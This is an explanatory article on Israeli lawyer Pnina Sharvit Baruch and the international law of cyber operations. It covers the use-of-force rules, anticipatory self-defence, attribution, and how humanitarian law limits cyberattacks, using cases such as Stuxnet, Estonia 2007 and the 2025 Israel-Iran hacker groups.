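# Pnina Sharvit Baruch and the International Law of Cyber Operations

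## Who Sharvit Baruch is and what she has published on cyber law

Pnina Sharvit Baruch is an Israeli lawyer and reserve colonel who headed the International Law Department of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) from 2003 to 2009. Since 2012 she has been a senior researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv. She writes mainly about the laws of war, Israel's conflict with the Palestinians and Israel's standing before international courts and institutions.

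The international law of cyber operations concerns what states may do to one another through computer networks, in peace and in war. States have written no treaty on cyber warfare, so lawyers ask how rules made for soldiers and bombs apply to operations that consist of sending code. Sharvit Baruch's published contribution to this field is small. In *Law and National Security*, Sharvit Baruch and Kurz (2014) published two chapters on cyberspace by other authors. In the same volume, she and the INSS research assistant Brandon Weinstock wrote an article that drew on a text about cyber law to discuss a possible strike on Syria. She is a much greater authority on the general rules than on their use in cyberspace, and readers can easily credit her with arguments made by the people she published.

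### Career

Sharvit Baruch joined the International Law Department of the Military Advocate General's unit, the legal branch of the IDF, in 1989 and stayed for twenty years. According to *Pnina Sharvit Baruch*, a CV on the website of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, she headed all the legal advisers who counselled commanders on operational law, and the job included round-the-clock advice during conflicts. An operational legal adviser tells a commander whether a planned strike, siege or detention would be lawful, often with little time to decide. She also advised the government, and from 1993 she served in Israel's delegations to negotiations with the Palestinians. In 2000 she was legal adviser to the security committee in the talks with Syria.

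After leaving the military, she taught public international law at Tel Aviv University until 2014, and gave a course on the subject to senior officers at the National Security College. She became head of a programme on law and national security at INSS. IJL describes the programme's subjects as including the use of force, the laws of armed conflict, occupation and counter-terrorism. It does not list cyber operations by name, but most of the rules that govern them come from the law on the use of force and the laws of armed conflict.

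In this career she saw first-hand how the IDF applied the laws of war to conventional operations, but it is much weaker evidence of her views on cyber operations. She retired in 2009, before the main legal texts on the subject existed. Her INSS staff biography, *Pnina Sharvit Baruch*, lists the topics on which she advised, from naval law to border demarcation, but not cyber operations. She may still have dealt with them, since military legal advice is mostly confidential.

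### The law she works with

*Jus ad bellum*, one of the two branches of the international law of force, governs when a state may use force against another. Its central rule is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force between states. The Charter has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to maintain or restore international peace, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. Most lawyers hold that an armed attack is graver than a mere use of force, so a state can be the victim of an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. In *Cyberwarfare and International Law*, a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Melzer (2011) therefore asked when, if ever, a cyber operation amounts to a use of force or an armed attack.

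International humanitarian law (IHL), also called *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. The rule of distinction allows them to direct operations only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality bans attacks they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Self-defence has a different proportionality test, which concerns how much force a state needs to defend itself.

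If one state's hackers shut down a power station in a neighbouring country, a lawyer applying *jus ad bellum* asks whether the shutdown was grave enough to count as an armed attack, because the neighbour may respond with force only if it was. Under IHL, the lawyer asks whether an armed conflict was going on, whether the station served the enemy's forces, and what would happen to civilians when hospitals and water pumps lost power. A state can comply with IHL or violate it whether it is the aggressor or is acting in lawful self-defence.

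The terms are less settled than the division between the two bodies of law. In their preface, Sharvit Baruch and Kurz use "law of armed conflict" to cover both, while Eitan Diamond, who wrote one of the book's cyber chapters, uses it to mean only IHL.

Some of these rules come from treaties, which bind the states that join them. Others belong to customary international law, which forms when states behave in a certain way and believe that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock's article gives an example of why both the practice and the belief matter. NATO states used force over Kosovo in 1999 without Security Council authorisation, but several of them offered a narrow list of factors instead of an explicit legal justification, which left it unclear whether they believed the law permitted their actions. Lawyers still disagree on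 whether a general right of humanitarian intervention emerged from the case.

Diamond pointed out that states rarely disclose their cyber capabilities, the operations they conduct or suffer, or how they interpret the rules. He also wrote that international law adapts slowly at the best of times, because no single legislature can amend it and states with opposed interests have to agree; some of the main IHL treaties are more than a century old. States have become more open about their legal views since he wrote. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that 37 states had published positions on the subject by October 2026. That is still fewer than one in five members of the United Nations, and a published position is better evidence of what a state believes than of how it acts in cyberspace.

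### The Tallinn Manual

Because there is little treaty law and little visible practice, the usual starting point is a book by private experts. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, sponsored a three-year project to examine how existing law applies to cyber warfare. The project produced *The Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2012), which first circulated online and was published as a book in 2013. It consists of numbered rules, each with a commentary explaining the experts' reasoning. The manual covers both *jus ad bellum* and IHL, and mostly concerns operations during armed conflict, according to *International Law and Cyber Operations*, the Atlantic Council's announcement of the second edition's launch.

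That second edition, Tallinn Manual 2.0, followed in 2017. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the United States Naval War College and the University of Exeter, directed the work, and Liis Vihul was managing editor. The experts added a good deal of law that applies outside war, including the law of the sea, human rights law and diplomatic law. They also covered state responsibility at length, including the rules of attribution, which determine whether a state is legally responsible for what a particular group of hackers did.

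The *Tallinn Manual* does not bind states. States make international law through treaties and custom, and a group of professors and practitioners cannot make it for them. On its *Tallinn Manual* page, CCDCOE states that the book represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state. A rule in the Manual therefore obliges a state only so far as it correctly restates existing custom or a treaty the state has joined. Where the experts stretched an old rule to cover new facts, a government is free to disagree. Legal advisers still consult the book because few other texts cover the questions in comparable detail.

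A third edition is in preparation. When the project began in 2021, CCDCOE invited experts around the world to suggest changes in light of emerging state practice. Just Security's biography of Marko Milanovic, one of the edition's general editors, still lists the work as ongoing.

### *Law and National Security*

The volume that Sharvit Baruch edited with Anat Kurz is INSS Memorandum 138, published in July 2014. A Hebrew volume with the same title and editors, *משפט וביטחון לאומי*, is Memorandum 133. The English volume has eight chapters, on subjects including targeted killing, the protection of offshore gas platforms and the state secrets privilege in American courts.

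The editors open their preface by quoting a judgment in which Aharon Barak, the former president of Israel's Supreme Court, wrote that a military commander must uphold the law even while the cannons roar. They then make a more practical case for the law: legal argument now pervades international politics, so a state that wants to belong to the international community must be ready for it. They add that understanding the law lets a government make full use of legal measures to defend its security, while ignoring it risks decisions with "negative political and security repercussions", much as ignoring operational facts would. They treat law as one of several things decision makers must weigh and do not claim that it should always prevail. In her 2015 article *National Security and International Legitimacy*, Sharvit Baruch put the moral case more strongly, arguing that Israel must keep to legal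 and moral norms even against enemies who flout them, since those enemies win a kind of victory if Israel gives up its values.

In the preface's only paragraph on cyberspace, Sharvit Baruch and Kurz call it the next frontier of technological advancement and "a growing potential theater of conflict". They observe that growing awareness of the dangers raises complex legal questions, then introduce the two chapters on the subject. They take no position on any of the questions, so the paragraph is evidence only that Sharvit Baruch thought the topic important by 2014.

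Diamond wrote the first of the two, "Applying International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Warfare". He was then a legal adviser in the delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross in Israel and the Occupied Territories, and the chapter carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily those of the Red Cross. INSS also states at the front of the book that the opinions in it are the authors' alone. Diamond mainly aimed to identify the open questions, and the fact that Sharvit Baruch edited the book does not show that she shares his conclusions about them.

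The second chapter, which has little to do with war, is by Deborah Housen-Couriel, then a research fellow at Tel Aviv University. It covers a conference in Dubai in December 2012 at which members of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, revised a technical treaty on telecommunications from 1988. They disagreed about who should run the internet. The United States, the European Union and their allies wanted companies and non-governmental bodies to keep sharing the work with states, while China, Russia and some Arab states wanted governments to have more control. Russia proposed that states should have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. Even a new article against spam caused alarm, because a government that decides what counts as spam may end up deciding what people can read. Israel sided with the Western group and argued that cyber security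 was outside the agency's remit. Of the 144 delegations with voting rights, 89 signed the revised treaty and 55 did not, so two versions were due to be in force for two groups of states from January 2015. Housen-Couriel saw in this a deeper conflict between national control and the right to send and receive information across borders, and she doubted that it had a solution. By 2023 she was teaching the course *Israeli and International Cybersecurity Law* at Hebrew University.

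INSS had held a conference on the same subjects in March 2014. Sharvit Baruch opened it, and Diamond gave a talk in Hebrew on whether the laws of war apply to cyber warfare. She had brought together academics, government and military lawyers, and human rights activists before an audience made up mostly of security people without legal training. She told The Jerusalem Post that most writing and lecturing on international law and security is in "lawyer-speak" and hardly reaches the non-lawyers who now need it. Ziv Bohrer of Bar-Ilan University acknowledged that security officials can find lawyers annoying, but pointed out that Israel won the war of 1948–1949 even though its army of 70,000 soldiers produced 2,424 court-martial judgments during it.

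### Who wrote what

No separate article by Sharvit Baruch on cyber operations was found in English or Hebrew. Her recent work for INSS covers the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants, the 2025 operational plan in Gaza, Iranian activity in the Strait of Hormuz and, in October 2026, the decline in Israel's international standing. Her author pages at Lawfare and Articles of War, where a specialist in this field might publish, list no cyber articles. In Hebrew she has written about *חוק הלוחמים הבלתי חוקיים*, Israel's 2002 law for detaining unlawful combatants, which she helped draft.

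*Operations in Cyberspace from the Perspective of International Law* (Ronen, 2018) is the INSS article most likely to be mistaken for Sharvit Baruch's. It is by Yaël Ronen, a professor at the Academic Center for Law and Science, who also lectured on the subject at an INSS conference on cyber regulation that year. The conference programme (INSS, 2018) lists a panellist with a similar name, Shani Sharvit of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, who is not Pnina Sharvit Baruch.

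The main early work in Hebrew on cyber warfare and law is a 149-page treatise by Colonel Sharon Afek, who was then second-in-command of the legal branch in which Sharvit Baruch had served. *Cyberwarfare*, a Jerusalem Post article by Bob, calls it the first major work on the subject in the language. An article by Afek in *Breaking the Rules and Changing the Game* is available in English. Another lawyer, Roy Schöndorf, the deputy attorney general for international law, presented Israel's official position in December 2020, according to CCDCOE's *National position of Israel (2020)*.

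Sharvit Baruch's only known use of a cyber law text is in the Syria article, where she and Weinstock quote the Tallinn Manual's commentary on how early a state may act against an attack that has not yet begun.

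## When a state may answer a cyber operation with force

On 21 August 2013 the Syrian government killed more than 1,000 of its own civilians in a chemical weapons attack. The United States considered striking Syria without the Security Council's authorisation, but called off the plan at the last minute. Three weeks after the attack, Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock wrote in *Military Intervention in Syria* (2013) that the legal basis for such a strike was "far from clear-cut". Their longer 2014 article, in a volume edited by Sharvit Baruch and Kurz, reached the same view and gave the full reasoning. The article deals with how early a state may use force against a danger that has not yet materialised. It does not discuss cyber operations, but a government that finds hostile code in its networks faces the same question.

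### The ban and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter made any attack on Syria unlawful unless an exception applied. It also prohibits threats of force, so Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock considered their analysis relevant to President Obama's public warnings, even though no strike followed. They first examined whether the Syrian opposition could consent to an attack. A government may invite foreign forces onto its territory, and some states had already recognised the opposition as the sole legitimate representative of the Syrian people. But the opposition was divided, held too little territory and could not govern, and many states still treated Assad's regime as the government.

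The Charter's exceptions did not justify force either. The Security Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990 and in Libya in 2011, but Russia and China blocked every attempt to do the same for Syria. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and Syria had not attacked the United States or its allies in the region. Stray shells had landed in Turkey and Israel, but it was questionable whether these amounted to an armed attack. A state also needs a request from another state before it can use force in that state's defence, and neither country had asked for American help. Syria's civilians had no right under Article 51 to request a foreign attack on their own government.

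### Acting before the attack

A state may sometimes use force in self-defence before it is attacked. Lawyers usually trace the conditions for this anticipatory self-defence to the *Caroline* affair. In 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, British forces entered an American port and destroyed a steamer that had been carrying men and munitions, killing two people. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock took this to mean that the threat must be concrete and force the only viable option. On the traditional reading, the attack must also be immediate.

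They called the general idea widely accepted, which slightly overstates the agreement. In *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks* (2024), Hines noted that the doctrine remains controversial, largely because Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs". Hines also noted that the International Court of Justice has never ruled on the doctrine.

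Obama had argued that Syria's chemical weapons could threaten Turkey, Jordan and Israel, or fall into the hands of terrorists. This argument did not meet the *Caroline* standard, since nobody was about to use the weapons against Syria's neighbours. Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock therefore turned to a wider reading of imminence, the window of opportunity test, taken from an article by Michael Schmitt and from the Tallinn Manual's commentary. According to the commentary, the window may open just before an attack or long before it. The test is whether a state that fails to act then could reasonably expect to be unable to defend itself effectively once the attack starts.

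Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock described this as "a growing understanding" and never said outright that it was the law. The two texts they quoted for the test are not independent, because Schmitt was also the Manual's general editor. The test has since gained some support from governments. CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a compilation of national positions, includes a 2017 speech by George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general. Brandis said that a state may act when an attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. He gave the example of a cyber operation that an attacker can launch in a split second, and asked whether the victim must really wait for that second.

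The Syrian case probably failed even this test. The regime still held the weapons, and there was no concrete threat to use them against American forces or allies. There was also no particular sign that terrorists were about to obtain them. The wider test relaxes the timing requirement, but a state still has to point to an attack that somebody is likely to carry out.

Another argument was based on deterrence. Obama warned that if Assad went unpunished, other tyrants would acquire poison gas and American troops might one day face it. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the State Department, suggested that this could support a claim of collective self-defence. Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock disagreed, writing that anticipatory force is lawful only against a state that threatens an armed attack, and cannot be used merely to deter that state from using certain weapons in future, "let alone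 other states".

### A flexible reading of the law

Since self-defence did not justify the planned strike on Syria, Britain claimed a right of humanitarian intervention. It said this right applied only if there was extreme distress on a large scale, there was no practicable alternative to force, and the force used was necessary, proportionate and limited in time and scope. The existence of such a right is disputed, and the strike fitted it badly because Britain and the United States wanted to stop the use of chemical weapons, while conventional weapons had killed far more Syrians. Some lawyers instead proposed using force to enforce the ban on chemical weapons. Critics replied that this would be a forcible reprisal, which international law prohibits.

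Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock then asked whether the rules should change. Harold Koh, another former State Department legal adviser, argued that a strict reading of the Charter reduces its several purposes to one, the protection of sovereignty. He thought a combination of grave facts could make force lawful in an extreme case. Customary law also changes when a state breaks the old rule and explains why it thinks its conduct lawful, and other states endorse the explanation. Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock regretted that the United States had given no official legal justification, because without one it could not help to form a new rule.

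They raised the main objection themselves: if the United States and its allies may stretch the law to suit their sense of what is moral, other states will do the same, and the whole prohibition on force between states could collapse. They answered that a rigid law may also collapse, because states will disregard it if it forbids force where logic and morality demand it. They found merit in both positions but thought the second more persuasive, and concluded that a flexible approach to the law on the use of force was "not only preferable, but also required".

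This answer is weaker than the rest of the article. It depends on a prediction about how states behave, supported mainly by a remark from Rosalyn Higgins, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, that states will disobey rules that no longer fit a changing world. They also proposed no limit on the flexibility, such as a list of conditions or a body to check a state's claim, and without one it is hard to see what would prevent the abuse they feared. The conclusion does not loosen their reading of self-defence. They had already found that Syria did not qualify, and they wanted flexibility for cases where self-defence was unavailable.

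In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France did strike Syria over chemical weapons. In *The Attack on Syria in Response to the Use of Chemical Weapons*, Sharvit Baruch (2018) pointed out that no Security Council resolution had authorised the attack and that it was very difficult to justify as self-defence. She added that the case once again highlighted the limitations of the existing rules. This is close to her 2014 position. All three articles, however, concern a government that attacked its own people, so they are poor evidence of how she would judge a conflict between two states, such as those with Iran in 2025 and 2026.

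### When code amounts to an armed attack

Imminence matters only if the anticipated operation would be an armed attack, and states agree that a cyber operation can be one. The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. Schmitt and Pakkam's *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024) reports that every state that has addressed what counts as a use of force in cyberspace looks at the operation's consequences. Ronen took the same approach in the 2018 INSS article. A cyber operation that derails a train or bursts a water main in a populated area is an armed attack, just as bombing the tracks from an aircraft would be.

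Ronen's example of physical damage was Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility spin out of control and destroy themselves. The worm might have given Iran a right of self-defence, but Ronen saw no real evidence that any specific state was behind it, so it was unclear against whom Iran could exercise that right. Hines, however, cites a 2012 Washington Post report in which officials attributed Stuxnet to American and Israeli experts.

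Cyber operations that cause no physical damage are harder to classify. After Estonia announced in April 2007 that it would move a Soviet-era war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, attackers disrupted the country's internet infrastructure for about a month. Two large banks shut down for several days, in a country where 95 per cent of banking transactions were digital, and emergency lines failed for an hour. Estonian politicians compared this to an invasion, though nobody died and no property was damaged. Ronen thought it very problematic to bar states from ever responding to such an operation with military means, because governments are unlikely to obey a rule that doesn't fit their real needs. To judge severity, a lawyer might consider how far the operation affected vital national interests, how quickly and directly the harm followed, how deeply the attackers intruded, and how far a state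 was involved.

Ronen also wrote that academics widely agree that operations with severe consequences can be armed attacks, but this overstates the agreement about operations that cause non-physical harm. Hines found no consensus on whether these can ever qualify, and O'Meara's *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (2025) quotes the view that "no bright line test exists". CCDCOE's compilation shows that governments differ too. France would include operations that cause considerable economic damage, while Finland has said only that the question of a collapsing financial system merits further consideration. France also said in 2019 that no state had yet classified a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

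Hines proposed reading the Charter to let a state answer a non-physical cyber operation with force if the operation fundamentally compromised the functioning or security of infrastructure the state needs to function as a state, or was about to do so. The victim state would need clear and convincing evidence of a hostile act. The test would cover the collapse of a banking system but not election propaganda or ordinary espionage. States have not adopted this reading.

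Uncertainty about the threshold can help an attacker. In *Cracking the Code* (2025), Kudrin considered how a militarily weak state that attacks a strong, heavily networked one can exploit the gap between a use of force and an armed attack. The International Court of Justice recognised this gap in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), and most governments and commentators accept it. The United States rejects it and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. Kudrin's example is NotPetya, malware that hit Ukraine in 2017 and that investigators traced to Russian state actors. It permanently destroyed data and cost companies such as Maersk and Merck billions of dollars, yet many states would not call it an armed attack because it caused no conventional physical harm.

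If the operation crosses the threshold, the victim's reply must still be proportionate. On one view, the reply should match the scale of the attack, which is difficult when the damage takes weeks or months to measure. On another, the victim may do what is necessary to achieve a legitimate purpose, such as destroying the attacker's capacity for further attacks. A cyber reply may also achieve little against a country with few networks. If the operation falls below the threshold, the victim can impose sanctions or take other unfriendly but lawful measures. It can also take countermeasures, which are acts that are normally illegal but become lawful when a state uses them to stop another state's wrongdoing.

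Kudrin's argument about the gap is sound, but the article uses the wrong definition of an armed attack. Kudrin took it from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which defines "attacks" for the purposes of IHL. That definition does not determine when a state has a right of self-defence. The division into weak and strong states is also too simple. Estonia in 2007 had the disadvantages of both, because it had little military power and depended heavily on its networks.

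### Finding out who is responsible

A state may use defensive force only against whoever attacked it, so it has to identify the attacker. The technical part is tracing an operation to particular machines and people. Attackers can work through botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or forge the address their traffic appears to come from. O'Meara writes that identification has become easier in recent years but remains complex and sometimes unreliable. According to Kudrin, investigators needed months to detect the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange operations and several more to identify the perpetrators. Ronen notes that some of the attacks on Estonia came from computers that Russian government institutions controlled, but others came from 177 other countries, and most of the machines were privately owned.

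Legally, a state is responsible for its own organs, including its army and intelligence services. It is also responsible for private hackers if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. International courts have disagreed about how much control this takes. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" over the specific operation, and the United States was therefore not held responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels it supported. In the 1999 *Tadić* case, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided that "overall control" of a group was enough.

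Eitan Diamond's chapter in Sharvit Baruch and Kurz sets out both tests to determine when cyber operations create an armed conflict between states, but the tests also matter for self-defence. Diamond adds in a note that the Yugoslavia tribunal dealt only with organised armed groups, and that it wanted stronger evidence of control if the group acted from outside the state's territory. Hackers who know one another only online may be too loosely connected for the easier test to apply.

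Diamond rejected a suggestion by some lawyers that a state should be presumed responsible for any operation that comes from its government's computers, unless it proves otherwise. He wrote that existing international law contains no such presumption, and that it could be extremely artificial, because attackers can easily assume a false identity and governments struggle to keep intruders out of their systems. An innocent state would have to prove that somebody else had used its computers. Diamond cited Rule 7 of the 2013 Tallinn Manual, under which the origin of an operation in government infrastructure is an indication that the state is associated with it, but not enough evidence to attribute it to the state.

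Governments also disagree on whether a victim must link an attack to a state. France and Brazil hold that only an attack attributable to a state gives rise to a right of self-defence. Germany and Denmark accept that an armed group acting alone can also commit an armed attack, so for them the control tests are not always decisive.

### Dormant code in a power grid

Suppose engineers find hostile code in the control system of a national power grid. It has done no damage, but it could shut the grid down on command. Investigators trace it to a server in a neighbouring state's interior ministry. Sharvit Baruch is not known to have discussed such a case. The analysis below applies the tests she and Weinstock described, together with the rules on attribution, but its conclusions are not hers.

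Dormant code in a power grid is probably not yet an armed attack. Iheuwa (2025), in *From Silent Infiltration to Strategic Risk*, explains that prevailing interpretations do not treat a dormant intrusion as an armed attack, even though it resembles a time bomb more than ordinary espionage. The victim state would therefore have to rely on anticipatory self-defence and show that activating the code would be an armed attack. A long blackout that killed hospital patients would be a strong candidate. A reduction in supply would not, even under Hines's broad test, because the grid would still function.

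Under the *Caroline* standard, the victim state may not use force. The code could stay dormant for months or years, so the danger is not instant. The government has time to deliberate and a choice of means, since its engineers can try to remove the code. This could change if the government learned that its neighbour was about to send the command and that only force would stop it.

The window of opportunity test does not require the blackout to be close, but it probably gives the same result. Now that the engineers have found the code, they may be able to delete it, repair the weakness that let it in or disconnect the affected equipment. O'Meara argues that such measures can make force unnecessary, and a state that can still protect itself in these ways is not losing its last chance of defence. The case for force would be much stronger if the code sat in equipment that took a year to replace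 and reliable intelligence showed that the neighbour planned to trigger it at the start of an invasion. Hayward (2017), in *Evaluating the “Imminence” of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense*, similarly argues that the last possible moment to act depends on how attackers develop and launch a particular cyber weapon.

The comparison with Syria partly supports caution. Sharvit Baruch and Weinstock did not accept that possessing dangerous weapons justified force without a concrete threat to use them, and dormant code may also never be used. But Syria kept its chemical weapons at home, while the intruder has placed this code inside the victim's grid. Its location is better evidence of a threat to a particular country, though the intruder may only want a bargaining chip. Under their reasoning about deterrence, a strike meant to deter the neighbour from planting code again would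 not be justified.

Governments would differ on the case. Australia's "last opportunity" standard could permit early action if the neighbour was clearly committed to an attack. France accepts pre-emptive force only against a cyberattack about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner", and Germany rules out strikes on a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack.

Under Tallinn Rule 7, the server's location in the ministry counts against the neighbouring state but does not prove responsibility, since a third party may have broken into it. If investigators show that the ministry's own officers planted the code, the state is responsible. It is also responsible if a criminal group planted the code on the ministry's instructions. If the ministry only paid the group and supplied its tools, and the group itself chose the grid as a target, the effective control test would probably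 not be met. The overall control test might be, but only if the ministry also helped to direct the group's general activities and the group was organised enough for the test to apply.

These inquiries could take months, and the window for effective defence might close before they end. The government would then have to choose between striking a state that may be innocent and waiting for an attack it may be unable to stop. Neither the *Caroline* standard nor the window of opportunity test solves this problem, because both concern when a state may act against an adversary it has already identified.

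## How the laws of war limit cyber operations

International humanitarian law covers a state's cyber operations only if they form part of an armed conflict, whether or not the state had the right to use force. A hacker who robs a bank in wartime, for example, may be an ordinary criminal. Eitan Diamond's chapter in the volume edited by Sharvit Baruch and Kurz covers this threshold before the rules on fighting.

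### When a cyber operation belongs to an armed conflict

If two states are already at war, IHL covers the cyber operations they conduct against each other as part of that war. But an operation's connection to the war is hard to prove. Diamond wrote that nobody can show it without knowing who carried out the operation.

It is harder to say whether cyber operations can create an armed conflict by themselves. An international armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, so the operation must be attributable to a state and amount to armed force. Diamond found broad agreement that code amounts to armed force if it destroys things as a bomb would, but not about code that cuts off water, electricity or oil without breaking anything. He reasoned that since IHL exists to protect people, it presumably ought to cover operations with such grave consequences.

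Diamond then cautioned that IHL also permits acts that peacetime law forbids. In an armed conflict, a party may kill enemy fighters and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, destroy military objectives, and cause some incidental harm to bystanders. A wider definition of armed conflict therefore permits killing and destruction in more situations, and people who want less violence may have good reason to prefer a narrow one. Diamond left the matter open because states had not shown which reading they accepted.

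His warning matters less between states, where the UN Charter's ban on force still applies whatever IHL permits, than inside a country, where the ban does not restrain a government fighting a group on its own territory. Such fighting is a non-international armed conflict only if the violence is intense enough and the group is organised enough. The group needs a command structure with enough discipline to sustain military operations and make its members obey IHL.

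Diamond thought that groups organised only online would "rarely, if ever" meet this requirement. Their members may never have met and may not know one another's names, so it is unclear who could give orders or punish a disobedient member. On this view, their operations are crimes rather than acts of war. He acknowledged that this conclusion might make people uneasy, because such a group could do as much damage as an armed conflict.

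### Hacker groups in the June 2025 war

The war between Israel and Iran that began on 13 June 2025 is a partial test of this claim. By some estimates, about 170 hacking groups were targeting Israel and 55 Iran. In *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War*, Corn (2025) concentrated on Predatory Sparrow, a pro-Israeli group, because more is known about it than about most of the others. Days after the war began, the group announced that it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, which serves Iran's armed forces. Customers could not withdraw cash or use their cards, and petrol stations that relied on the bank's payment system also had trouble. A day later the group took about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and sent it to addresses from which nobody can recover it.

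Israel and Iran were already at war, so international humanitarian law applied whether or not the hackers were organised. But whether they were organised still affected what Iran could lawfully do to them. In the American view, a party may attack members of an organised armed group because of their membership alone, and may detain them until the conflict ends. Others regard such people as civilians, whom the enemy may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

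Predatory Sparrow had run sophisticated, coordinated operations for several years, with disciplined public messages, and Corn thought this showed more than a minimal degree of organisation. But the public knows almost nothing about its members or leaders, so he could not say whether it qualified as an organised armed group. The second Tallinn Manual records disagreement among its experts about whether a purely virtual group could ever qualify, since its leaders would have to enforce IHL on people they never meet.

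The case does not refute Diamond, because his argument concerns people connected only loosely through the internet, and a group can operate online without being loosely connected. Some observers describe Predatory Sparrow as a team of state-sponsored military hackers. If they are right, its members may work under ordinary officers. Many of the other groups may fit Diamond's description better, but Corn gives too little detail about them to confirm it.

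### What counts as an attack

Once IHL applies, most of its detailed rules on fighting, including proportionality, cover only attacks. Diamond argued that the basic principles apply beyond attacks, because the treaty that codifies them also refers to military operations in general. On this reading, a party must direct all its operations at military objectives and take constant care to spare civilians. The US Department of Defense disagrees in part. Its Law of War Manual, which Corn quotes, allows a cyber operation below the attack threshold to target civilians or civilian objects if militarily necessary.

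Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, an attack is any act of violence against the enemy, including a defensive one. Lawyers judge whether an act is violent by its consequences, so sending code can be an attack. Under Rule 30 of the 2013 Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

The main dispute is whether a machine that is physically intact but no longer works counts as damaged. Diamond thought it would make no sense to deny that an operation was an attack just because nothing broke, if it disabled vital infrastructure and hurt a great many people. He thought it equally unreasonable to call every interference with a computer an attack. IHL lets a party impose economic sanctions on an enemy population, spread propaganda and jam civilian broadcasts, so the cyber equivalents are not attacks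 either. In his view, an operation that stops things working in the physical world is fairly clearly an attack. An operation that only disrupts communication between computers is much harder to classify, even if it paralyses a financial institution. The outage at Bank Sepah was such a case.

Governments have since taken different positions on whether a cyber operation must cause physical harm to count as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, counted 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their published positions; most states have said nothing about it. Six of the 24, including Israel, broadly require physical harm, twelve do not, and six have not decided or do not elaborate.

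Other positions fall in between. Liivoja (2026), in *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, explains that most of the Tallinn experts counted a loss of function as damage if physical parts had to be replaced. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, France goes further and includes temporary failures if the enemy has to act to restore the system, for instance by reinstalling a network. It excludes an operation that only floods a propaganda site with traffic until nobody can open it. Costa Rica considers ransomware that encrypts data an attack, even though the victim may recover the data.

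A wide definition of attack protects civilians, but it can also expose more people to lethal force. The second Tallinn Manual treats a group as "armed" if it can conduct cyber attacks. If disabling a website's servers is an attack, many more hacker groups count as armed, and in the American view the enemy may kill the members of those that are also organised. Diamond's warning about the licence to kill concerned only armed conflict, but it applies here too.

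### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Under the rule of distinction, a party may attack an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation would offer a definite military advantage. An attacker in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians must presume it is civilian. Distinction is hard to apply in cyberspace because soldiers and civilians use the same cables, routers and satellites. On the prevailing view, military use turns a dual-use object into a military objective. Diamond concluded that almost all the world's cyber infrastructure could become a target, which would leave distinction "largely devoid of protective value".

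This is slightly overstated. The second half of the test still excludes a router that carries a few military messages if the network would send them another way, because destroying it would bring no definite advantage. But the general point is sound. Because military data crosses many countries, Diamond warned that every cyber war was potentially a world war. In wars between states, the law of neutrality limits this danger. A belligerent may act against infrastructure in a neutral country only if that country fails to stop the enemy from misusing it, the threat is serious and immediate, and no other timely response is feasible. These limits do not apply in a non-international conflict.

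The principle of distinction still prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Diamond gave the example of a virus or worm that copies itself uncontrollably, so its sender cannot confine the harm to military systems.

If distinction protects so little, civilians depend mainly on proportionality. Diamond found it "only reasonable" to count the loss of civilian services as damage when weighing an attack, though he could not say which disruptions were serious enough. Attackers also struggle to foresee the effects, because they have little experience and systems depend on one another. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, adds that an enemy may disguise its network to hide its weaknesses, which also keeps the attacker from working out which civilians rely on it.

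A cyberattack can harm people even when it breaks no equipment. In *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace*, Kolb and Germanier (2025) cite a June 2024 cyberattack that disrupted blood services at London hospitals and led to one death and 14 cases of moderate harm.

The duty of precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to learn what they are about to hit. For Diamond, this may mean having technical experts analyse the target network and the systems connected to it. If the planners lack the expertise, they must call off the attack. The defending side also has a duty to keep military and civilian systems apart as far as feasible, but Diamond doubted that this would often be possible. He saw more promise in backing up essential data and preparing to repair civilian systems quickly.

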